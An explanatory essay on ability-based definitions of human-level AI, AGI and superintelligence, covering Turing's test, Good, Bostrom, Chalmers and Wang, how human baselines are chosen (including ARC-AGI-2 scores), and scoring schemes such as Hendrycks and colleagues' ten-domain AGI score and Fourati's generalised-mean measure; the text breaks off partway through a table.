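# Defining human-level and superhuman AI by human abilities, and what follows from the definition

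## What it means to define AI by human abilities

Many definitions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compare machines with people. A company, regulator or forecaster chooses a range of tasks and a human standard, such as the average adult or the best specialist in a field, then calls a machine human-level or superhuman according to how well it does those tasks compared with that standard. Such definitions are ability-based (philosophers also call them functional) because they specify what a system must be able to do but not how it must do it. A structural definition adds a condition about the machine's internal workings, for instance that it must match the brain in complexity or run the same processes.

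Human-level AI performs at least as well as a stated human standard over a stated range of tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has broad competence. Most writers measure that breadth against a person's, but they disagree about which person to use and how much of that person's breadth the AI must match, so the term means little unless the writer defines it.

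### Turing's test

The ability-based approach is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator uses typed answers to try to tell which of two hidden players is a man and which is a woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

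Turing used typed answers to draw a "fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, so that nobody would mark a machine down for lacking skin or a voice. He didn't think its inner workings should count either. He thought people made too much of the fact that computers and nerves both use electricity. He considered the likeness superficial, because Charles Babbage had planned a universal computer with purely mechanical parts in the nineteenth century, and because chemistry matters in nerves at least as much as electricity does.

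A harder objection was that a digital computer jumps between separate states, whereas the nervous system varies continuously, and a small error in the size of an incoming impulse can change a neuron's output a good deal. Turing granted this but denied that it affected the game. His example was the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine whose answers are slightly off. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what such a machine will give for pi. But it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would then have great trouble telling the two machines apart.

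Turing claimed less for the test than some readers did. The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that Turing had defined thinking, for the purposes of his paper, as answering questions in a manner resembling a human being. Turing himself offered the test only as a sufficient condition for thinking. He allowed that a machine might fail it because it does something worth calling thinking that is very different from what a person does. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator tells the witness to add 34957 to 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621, which is a hundred too low. Whether or not Turing intended the slip, a machine that added correctly in an instant would give itself away, so a machine needs human weaknesses as well as human strengths to do well on the test.

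### Three definitions by ability

A test of whether machines resemble people is no use for discussing machines that are better than people. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

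Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not specify how engineers would build it, though he had views on the question. He believed that the first one would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", because the cortex, by his figures, has about five billion neurons working in parallel. He doubted that even a million-fold advantage in pulse speed would let a computer do without parallel processing. He added that this was not entirely certain, since a machine made of reliable components might need far fewer operations than the brain performs. He declined to guess the principles of later machines. A machine with no neural circuitry that far outdid every human thinker would still be ultraintelligent by his definition.

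In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, first written in 1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among those fields he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He would accept a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured cortical tissue, conscious or not. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no single person can, because he denied that they are intellects. In many fields they also do worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The word "intellect" therefore limits which things can qualify before anyone measures their abilities, in what otherwise looks like a definition based purely on abilities.

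In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) defined three levels of AI by comparison with human intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He stipulated that intelligence here means behaviour and dispositions to behave, judged by a system's physical outputs. This allowed him to set aside the objection of philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block, who argue that a machine could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. He replied that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent.

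The ladder's comparison with the mouse rests on a strong assumption, that intelligence can be measured on a scale where distances are meaningful. Placing a machine above the cleverest person requires only a ranking. Chalmers acknowledged that many people doubt there is any single measure of intelligence, and that rescaling the measure, perhaps logarithmically, could break his argument that AI+ leads to AI++. He also gave a version of the argument based on particular capacities, such as programming ability, rather than intelligence in general.

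Practical tests for AGI also depend on what a system can do. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four, none of which includes a condition on what is inside the machine. Three of the tests are passing for human in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, and taking a university degree alongside human students. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed the most demanding one, the "employment test", which requires machines to be able to do the economically important jobs that people hold.

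### A definition that mentions the brain

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, M. A. Gubrud's 1997 conference paper on the arms races that new technologies might set off, defines advanced artificial general intelligence by both structure and ability. Such a system must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". It must also be able to acquire general knowledge, reason from it, and stand in for a person at almost any point in industrial or military work. Gubrud then loosens the structural condition. The systems may follow the brain's design but do not have to, and they do not have to be conscious. For Gubrud, the important condition is that they can replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

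A machine can meet one part of this definition and fail another. If it did every job on Gubrud's list but was far simpler inside than a brain, it would fit the remark about what matters but not the opening words. Anyone who applied the definition strictly would have to choose between the two parts, and would also need a measure of complexity, which Gubrud did not provide.

### Five ways to resemble a mind

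In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang offers a finer classification than ability versus structure. He argues that anyone who tries to build AI has already decided, knowingly or not, in what respect the machine should resemble a human mind. He describes both the machine and the mind by three sequences: the percepts P it receives, the internal states S it passes through, and the actions A it takes. C stands for the computer, H for the human, and ≈ for "is similar to"; lowercase letters stand for a single percept or action.

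| Kind of likeness | What has to match | In Wang's notation | Where the definitions fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, inner states and outputs | P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H | Only Gubrud's leans this way |
| Behaviour | The streams of inputs and outputs | P_C ≈ P_H, A_C ≈ A_H | Turing's test |
| Capability | The solution to a given problem | p_C ≈ p_H, a_C ≈ a_H | Good, Bostrom, Chalmers, Nilsson, most of Gubrud |
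| Function | The rule that turns one problem into a solution | a = f(p) for each, with f_C ≈ f_H | None of them |
| Principle | The rule that turns a whole experience into a whole course of action | A = F(P) for each, with F_C ≈ F_H | Wang's own definition |

Defining AI by structure is attractive because human intelligence comes from the brain, so a faithful model of the brain looks like the most reliable way to reproduce it. Wang objects that this ties intelligence too closely to humans. An engineer can reasonably aim to build something that flies or something that flies like a bird, but one who confuses the two goals will reject good aircraft. Wang counts brain-modelling projects as structural approaches but not artificial neural networks, because the design must be judged by its similarity to the brain, not merely inspired by it. So Good's guess about neural circuitry, even if correct,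 would not by itself have made his machine a structural approach.

Wang classifies Turing's test under behaviour and Nilsson's definition under capability. The definitions from Good, Bostrom and Chalmers also belong under capability. Chalmers refers to behaviour, but he uses outputs to judge how good they are and doesn't expect AI++ to act like a person. Wang's formula for capability requires solutions similar to human ones. A superhuman machine produces better ones, so the ≈ in the formula has to become "at least as good as" to fit these definitions. Wang uses "function" to mean a single cognitive operation, such as planning or learning, which textbooks cover in separate chapters. This is narrower than the sense in which an ability-based definition is functional.

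Wang takes a side in the dispute he catalogues. He prefers to define intelligence by principle, as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". His objections to defining it by capability still have some force. If intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems, someone has to specify which problems. The usual answer is those that only a human mind can solve, but that set shrinks every time a machine solves one. People also hesitate to call a program intelligent when it just tries every possibility, however well that works. Bostrom's wording avoids the first problem, because a field of human thought still counts after machines have entered it. It doesn't avoid the second, because a machine that beat everyone in practically every field by enumeration alone would meet his definition, unless someone argued that it is not an intellect.

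The choice among the five also affects whether "superintelligence" means anything. Wang argues that if intelligence is a set of solvable problems, machines may well overtake people, since their set keeps growing while the human one stays roughly fixed. If intelligence is a set of principles, whoever builds an intelligent machine already understands them. The machine may be more powerful than a person at some problems, but people can still understand it, and Wang sees no room for a further kind of intelligence above it.

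### Brain emulation and the three senses of "brute force"

One proposed route to human-level AI, brain emulation, does draw on biology. It means running a model of a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce the brain's approximate behaviour. Chalmers uses the term this way and bases one of his arguments that AI is possible on it. The phrase "brute force" fits this route and two others, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

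In brute-force emulation, engineers would record a brain in detail and simulate it neuron by neuron, using computing power in place of an understanding of how the brain produces intelligence. In the 1960s, Good estimated that simulating a whole person might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. That would buy ten billion neurons, but Bostrom, who also started from neurons when he estimated the hardware for human-level AI, put the number in a brain at about a hundred billion.

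People also speak of brute force when builders improve a learning system by giving it more computation and training, without copying a brain. Chalmers describes the general method as an initial system plus a learning algorithm that produces AI in the right environment. Turing reached a similar idea by arithmetic. He thought the imitation game would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years to fill it. He proposed instead to program a simple "child machine" and educate it. Bostrom also favoured learning over hand-coding, though he complained that backpropagation, the usual algorithm for training artificial neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers have since used it to train far larger networks. Bostrom called backpropagation biologically unrealistic, so on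 his view they did not succeed by imitating the brain.

The remaining sense is re-running evolution by breeding a population of AI systems through variation and selection. Chalmers reasons that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, so people, who can think ahead, should in principle be able to do it much faster. He concedes that an opponent could argue that evolution depended on enormous luck, or that its history is too complex to duplicate. Turing also compared developing his child machine to evolution, likening changes in the machine to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

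Cheaper computing helps with all of these, but their other requirements differ. For example, a well-trained network is not evidence that anyone can record a brain in enough detail to copy it.

### Two inferences from matching abilities

People often draw conclusions from an ability-based definition that it does not imply, so those conclusions need other support. One is that a machine that does what people do must do it in roughly the same way. Newell and colleagues came close to this in a 1958 passage on chess that MIRI quotes, where they wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". A little further on, they cautioned that there might be a trick to chess, a device as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, which would play excellently and explain nothing about people.

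The other inference is that emulation, or copying a brain with enough computing power, is the main way to build a machine that matches human abilities, because brains show that such abilities can exist. Wang reports a common belief that brain modelling is the more fundamental approach, because human behaviour will appear once the simulation is accurate. He doubts this because behaviour also depends on a human body and human experience. Chalmers thinks emulation is feasible, but he says that his arguments that AI is possible do not show how anyone will first achieve AI.

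## Choosing the people, the tasks and the pass mark

Before anyone can apply a definition based on human abilities, someone has to choose which people to compare the machine with, which tasks to set, how to combine the results, and how much time, money and help each side gets. Published definitions make these choices differently, and many leave at least one open.

### Which people

Choosing a wider group of people tends to lower the pass mark. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of the whole population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so it may be easier for an AI system to match than a sample of educated, healthy people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks require knowledge that people mostly develop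 by adulthood and through schooling. That standard is sensible for everyday competence but works badly for specialist skills. The average adult cannot read an X-ray or translate Japanese, so a machine could pass at either task while still doing it very poorly.

Comparing the machine only with people who have the relevant skill avoids this problem. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, does this for every level above the lowest. It would compare a system's English writing, for instance, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

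| Level | Performance on a task | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
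| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as nine in ten skilled adults. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits many existing definitions of AGI best, but they match OpenAI's definition to "Exceptional". One person can therefore use "AGI" to mean a system that matches the median professional, while another uses it to mean one that matches the top one per cent.

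The Competent level is also harder to reach than it sounds, because the comparison group changes with the task. A system has to match the median translator at translation and the median programmer at programming. If the list of tasks covers enough professions, no single person would reach the level.

The best individual is the right standard for claims about superintelligence, and Good and Bostrom both chose it. Anyone who claims that a machine outdoes every human has to compare it with the best one. That comparison is easy in chess, which has ratings and a world title, but much harder in general wisdom, one of the fields Bostrom lists, because nobody ranks people by wisdom.

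Comparing AI with organisations instead of individuals could set an even higher standard. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes only intellects, which excludes companies and the scientific community. If he had included them, a critic could say that superintelligence existed long before computers. His definition also compares machines with individuals, so a machine could outperform every individual scientist and meet the definition, yet still achieve less than the scientific community.

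Bostrom later gave groups their own category. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* cites his 2014 book, which defines the term as a system of many smaller intellects whose performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains that he reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups. Companies still don't qualify, now because they are not capable enough, whereas in the 1990s he excluded them partly because of the kind of thing they are.

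### Two human scores on one test

After choosing a group of people, the writer of a definition still has to decide which of their results to use. The choice makes a large difference on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI competitions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) listed human scores of 60 per cent for the average of its human panel and 100 per cent for "at least 2 humans".

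Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe the testing behind these numbers in *ARC-AGI-2*. They tested 407 people in a conference room, in 90-minute sessions, and paid them $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Occupation, mathematical background and the other traits they recorded were not clearly related to performance. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, or at least one of its parts, within two attempts.

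The 100 per cent therefore results from how the puzzles were selected. On average nine or ten people tried each puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, so a puzzle that seven or eight of them failed could still count as one that humans solve. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, adds that some very hard puzzles will be included by luck. If nine people try a puzzle and each has a one in nine chance of solving it, two or more will succeed about 26 per cent of the time. The LessWrong post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100 per cent on the 120 puzzles behind the public leaderboard.

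There are also several averages to choose from:

| Human score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved, after the removal of the others |
| 75% | Successful attempts, grouped by puzzle, after selection |
| 66% | Test grids solved, across all evaluations and attempts |
| 62% | Test grids solved in the main sessions, including many that the team later dropped |
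| 60% | The panel average in the launch announcement |
| 53% or lower | The LessWrong author's estimate for the leaderboard puzzles |

The same post reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85 per cent, which is far above human level by any of the averages but below it by the 100 per cent standard. Comparing the score with an average shows whether the machine beats a typical test-taker, while comparing it with 100 per cent shows whether people can solve any puzzles that the machine can't. ARC Prize cares about the second comparison because it defines AGI as the point at which nobody can find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, although a puzzle that only two people in ten can solve is not easy for humans.

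### Which tasks

Many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues, who use "cognitive" to mean non-physical, note that robots lag behind software and treat physical skill as useful but not required for AGI. They do require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. Leaving out physical work makes a definition easier to test and to meet, but a forecast of AI's effect on nursing or construction would have to include it.

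The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes a physical task, working as a competent cook in any kitchen, among his five tests for AGI. Others are to understand a film and to write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of these tests could show that a system is not AGI, but they doubt that passing all five would show that it is.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". One advantage of this definition is that money provides a ready measure of which tasks count. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined market value. They would also count ability alone, because a system may be able to do a job but never earn anything from it, for legal or social reasons. The charter doesn't say whether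 physical work is included, though people earn a good deal of money from it. Morris and colleagues infer that it isn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. Readers will argue about what the definition covers if they can interpret it only by looking at the company's staffing decisions.

The research group AI Impacts (2014) quotes a stricter definition from two surveys of AI experts, in which "high-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

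A definition can also require the ability to learn tasks, rather than present skill at a fixed list of them. The roboticist Murray Shanahan defines AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. A machine that can't do your accounts today but could learn to in a week could still meet his definition, even though it would fail a test of present skill.

The choice of tasks can make an AI system look better or worse relative to people. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that benchmarks typically reward performance on well-specified tasks, such as exam-style questions. A system can be superhuman at these tasks but very brittle in open-ended situations. ARC Prize instead favors people by looking for puzzles that are easy for them and hard for machines. A low score on such puzzles reveals a real gap, but it doesn't show how the machine compares with people on a typical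 day's work.

### Every task, most tasks or an average

The natural way to read "can do anything a person can do" seems to be as requiring human performance on every task. AI Impacts pointed out that the first machine to count as "human-level" by this standard would look more like a very superhuman one, because a machine's abilities improve at different rates. By the time the last of its mental skills reaches human level, many of the others will be far above it.

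This uneven profile, with abilities far above the human standard in some tasks and below it in others, matters to anyone who wants the definition to serve as a warning, because the changes that people predict from human-level AI could arrive before any machine technically qualifies. Trivial exceptions can also determine whether AI meets the rule. If a few diners insist on human waiters, AI will never entirely take over the job, though AI Impacts thinks those exceptions would make little difference.

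AI Impacts considered a looser rule, "competitive with a human", under which superhuman talents make up for missing skills, but found it hard to define meaningfully. Companies already pay more for some machines than they would for a person, so a rule based on what companies pay might count a microscope as superhuman.

Morris and colleagues require their Competent AGI to reach the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and allow it to do better or worse on the rest. They leave the exact share as an open research question. In one place they write of passing the majority of a benchmark, and in another they expect the required share to be very high, though probably short of 100 per cent. A system could meet a 51 per cent threshold years before it met a 95 per cent one.

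An average gives a precise answer and hides failures. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes it as

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here A is the system, τ is a task, and μ is a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, in other words its weight. B is the budget of computing, time and tools, and Π is the score. E means the expected value, so G is the weighted average score. Majumdar also gives a measure that is less forgiving of failures:

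G_{μ,δ}(A; B) = the highest θ for which P_{τ∼μ}(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The measure is the highest mark θ that the system reaches on all but a share δ of the tasks. If δ is a half, the system reaches θ on at least half of the tasks. As δ shrinks towards zero, the measure comes closer to requiring the system to reach θ on every task.

### Money, time and tools

AI Impacts separates AI that can do what a human can, at any cost, from AI that can do so as cheaply as a human. A machine that did one person's work for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level only in the first sense. Such a machine could still matter to anyone worried that an AI might obtain resources illicitly, but AI has to be competitively priced to affect jobs and economic growth.

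Prices can change quickly. ARC Prize put the cost of its human panel at $17 a task, though it believed people could do the work for $2 to $5. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3-preview scored 88 per cent on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which beat the average person, but at an estimated $20,000 a task it cost far more than a person. According to the LessWrong post, GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 a task.

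Time limits and pay also affect people's scores. The LessWrong author points out that people had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn the most by giving up quickly on difficult ones. If many people did so, the averages understate how well they could have scored by persisting.

It is harder to decide which tools each side may use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes giving people and machines the same instructions and the same access to external tools. That makes the comparison fair, but it may not resemble ordinary work. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) argues that people almost always think with the help of something else, such as a piece of paper, a phone or a colleague. Morris and colleagues suggest choosing the tools to suit the purpose of the comparison. To find out whether a self-driving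 car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because the car would replace that kind of driver.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can build AI agents. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. The human standard is therefore a person working with a recent AI model. This standard rises whenever the assistant improves, so a machine could get better every year without reaching it. The benchmark's own agent did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either.

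Readers can judge these choices only if the testers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, tells developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, how the developer recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

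### One system under four definitions

Suppose a company tests a new system on six abilities, each marked out of 100. All of the numbers are invented.

| Ability | System | Average adult | Median skilled adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96 | 35 | 80 |
| Translation | 90 | 10 | 78 |
| Programming | 88 | 5 | 75 |
| Planning a long project | 61 | 60 | 72 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 52 | 50 | 70 |
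| Cooking in a strange kitchen | 8 | 65 | 85 |

The company asks four people whether the system is human-level. Each uses a definition that differs from the previous one in a single respect.

| Definition | Comparison that decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the average adult at every ability | Cooking: 8 against 65 | Not human-level |
| At least as good as the average adult on average | 65.8 against 37.5 | Human-level |
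| At least as good as the median skilled adult on average | 65.8 against 76.7 | Not human-level |
| The same, but for the five cognitive abilities only | 77.4 against 75 | Human-level |

The verdict on this one system changes with how its results are combined, which people it is compared with and which tasks it is tested on. It can also change with the conditions. If the system costs ten times what a skilled person charges, it fails any definition that requires it to match human prices. A "most tasks" rule doesn't settle the verdict either, because the system matches skilled adults on three of the five cognitive abilities. That is enough if "most" means a simple majority, but not if it means 90 per cent.

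With the six abilities weighted equally, Majumdar's stricter measure gives 88 if the system is allowed to fall short on three of them, 52 if it is allowed to fall short on one, and 8 if it is not allowed to fall short on any. The example also illustrates AI Impacts' point, because the system has to improve at cooking before it meets the first definition, and by then it may already have surpassed every human mathematician.

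Readers need all six scores to apply whichever definition suits their purpose, because they can't recover the scores from the verdict alone. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish a model's level on each kind of task in its documentation. They rated the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, and therefore Emerging overall.

### Whether people are a good yardstick

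Majumdar could cite the example as support. He argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and because there is no agreed set of tasks, way of combining abilities or budget of resources. He concludes that it is a "sociological comparison" and cannot define AGI. I think he is right about the phrase on its own, but he also offers a remedy by requiring any claim of AGI to name its tasks, their weights, its measure of performance and its budget. Others can check a claim that does this and takes its pass mark from a stated sample of people, though it may not hold for other people or tasks.

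He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose the label. How serious this is depends on the kind of change. If scores run from 0 to 1, shifting one per cent of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01, so only a system very close to the pass mark would lose the label. Rewording every task slightly could lower the average much more, because a brittle system might then fail many of them.

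*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* is just as critical of the idea of a standard human, but it uses human data to fix the units of its scales. It argues that, as with the metre or the degree Celsius, the choice of reference matters less than having a common scale, here one for comparing different groups of people and different AI systems. It proposes reporting a level for each ability instead of a single label.

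In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object to making human-level ability the target. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but is bad at chess by the standard of ordinary chess programs. They say it is circular to define generality by what humans do and then hold up humans as the model of it. They also call the definition from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, inconsistent and needlessly narrow.

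Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is stronger if "general" means able to do anything at all. But a definition of human-level AI does not need people to be general in that sense. An economist who wants to know when machines could take over human jobs has reason to care about the tasks people can do, however small a fraction of all possible tasks they are.

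Their replacement also depends on a comparison with humans. A system with superhuman adaptable intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns. Someone still has to decide which humans it must exceed and which tasks are useful, and the paper leaves the definition of usefulness to other work.

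Defenders of measuring AI against people also argue, more modestly, that people are the only known example of broad competence. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this argument to both Hendrycks's group and Morris's. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers a later set of puzzles, describes people as "our only proof point of general intelligence". Dietrich and colleagues doubt that even people have general intelligence, because they have failed for generations to solve certain social and ethical problems. The argument still holds if it claims only breadth. One person can learn to cook, argue, drive and keep accounts, so a single system can combine such abilities, and a test that people have passed is possible to pass. This doesn't make human performance an upper limit, or a goal that engineers ought to pursue.

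Some critics would rather not build AI to replace people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) criticises the habit of celebrating autonomous systems that beat people, and Dietrich and colleagues want AI that complements people and works with them. Those are reasons to build and test different things, but a government that wants to know whether machines can already do its citizens' jobs still has to compare the two.

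## Turning the definition into a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to turn an ability-based definition into a number. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent, with AGI at 100. Its account of what such an adult can do is based on the research behind human intelligence tests.

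### Ten domains at ten points each

The AGI definition takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges human abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as induction (working out a rule from examples) at the bottom. Psychologists built it from a century of test results, and most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow it. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an overview by the psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. McGrew also worked on the AGI definition, which has ten domains and leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement.

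Each domain is worth ten points out of 100.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
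| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
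| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain's ten points among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction two, understanding other people's beliefs two, planning one, and inferring an unstated rule from feedback one. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the point for inferring rules from feedback.

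The framework is a list of tasks, not a dataset or an automatic test. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. That should keep the scale useful for longer than a fixed set of questions would be. But two graders may give the same system different totals, so a difference of a few points means little.

A score of 100 requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. It represents someone who has mastered every area tested, so many graduates would presumably fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the score doesn't directly predict automation, because they left out specialised skills that employers pay for.

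### What the scores show, and their age

GPT-5's total is about twice GPT-4's, with most of the gain in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored anything for long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. The tasks in that domain require a system to remember what it learned on an earlier day, for instance by summarising the ending of a novel draft it read yesterday. A system that can't do this has to be given the same background again in every conversation. Both models could quickly retrieve facts from their training, but neither got any points for avoiding made-up facts.

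There seem to be no published scores for models released in 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses the original scores. The 57 per cent is therefore the score of one model from 2025 and shouldn't be used as a measure of current AI. In the original paper, the group thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year, and testing that forecast on the same scale would require grading newer models.

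### A stricter average

Adding up the domain scores lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with full marks in everything except memory storage would score 90 per cent and still have a form of amnesia. They advise developers to report the whole profile of scores, and they say that other weights could be reasonable.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of combining the same scores. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages controlled by an exponent p:

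AGI_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores in the n domains. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result. As p falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the lowest single score.

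A hypothetical system scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81, but its geometric mean is 0 because the product of the scores is 0. The table shows what happens if the tenth score improves.

| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81.1 | 57.4 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 82 | 72.2 | 50 |
| 50 | 86 | 84.9 | 83.3 |

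A single low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply because small numbers have large reciprocals. The reciprocal of 1 is 1, while the reciprocals of nine scores of 90 add up to only 0.1, so a domain with a score of 1 outweighs the other nine combined.

Fourati doesn't choose a single exponent. The final score is the average of AGI_p over every value of p from −1 to 1:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGI_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

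"AUC" stands for "area under the curve", since the integral measures the area under a graph of AGI_p against p. The curve is flat if a system scores equally in every domain. If its scores are uneven, the curve drops as p falls, which lowers the average.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
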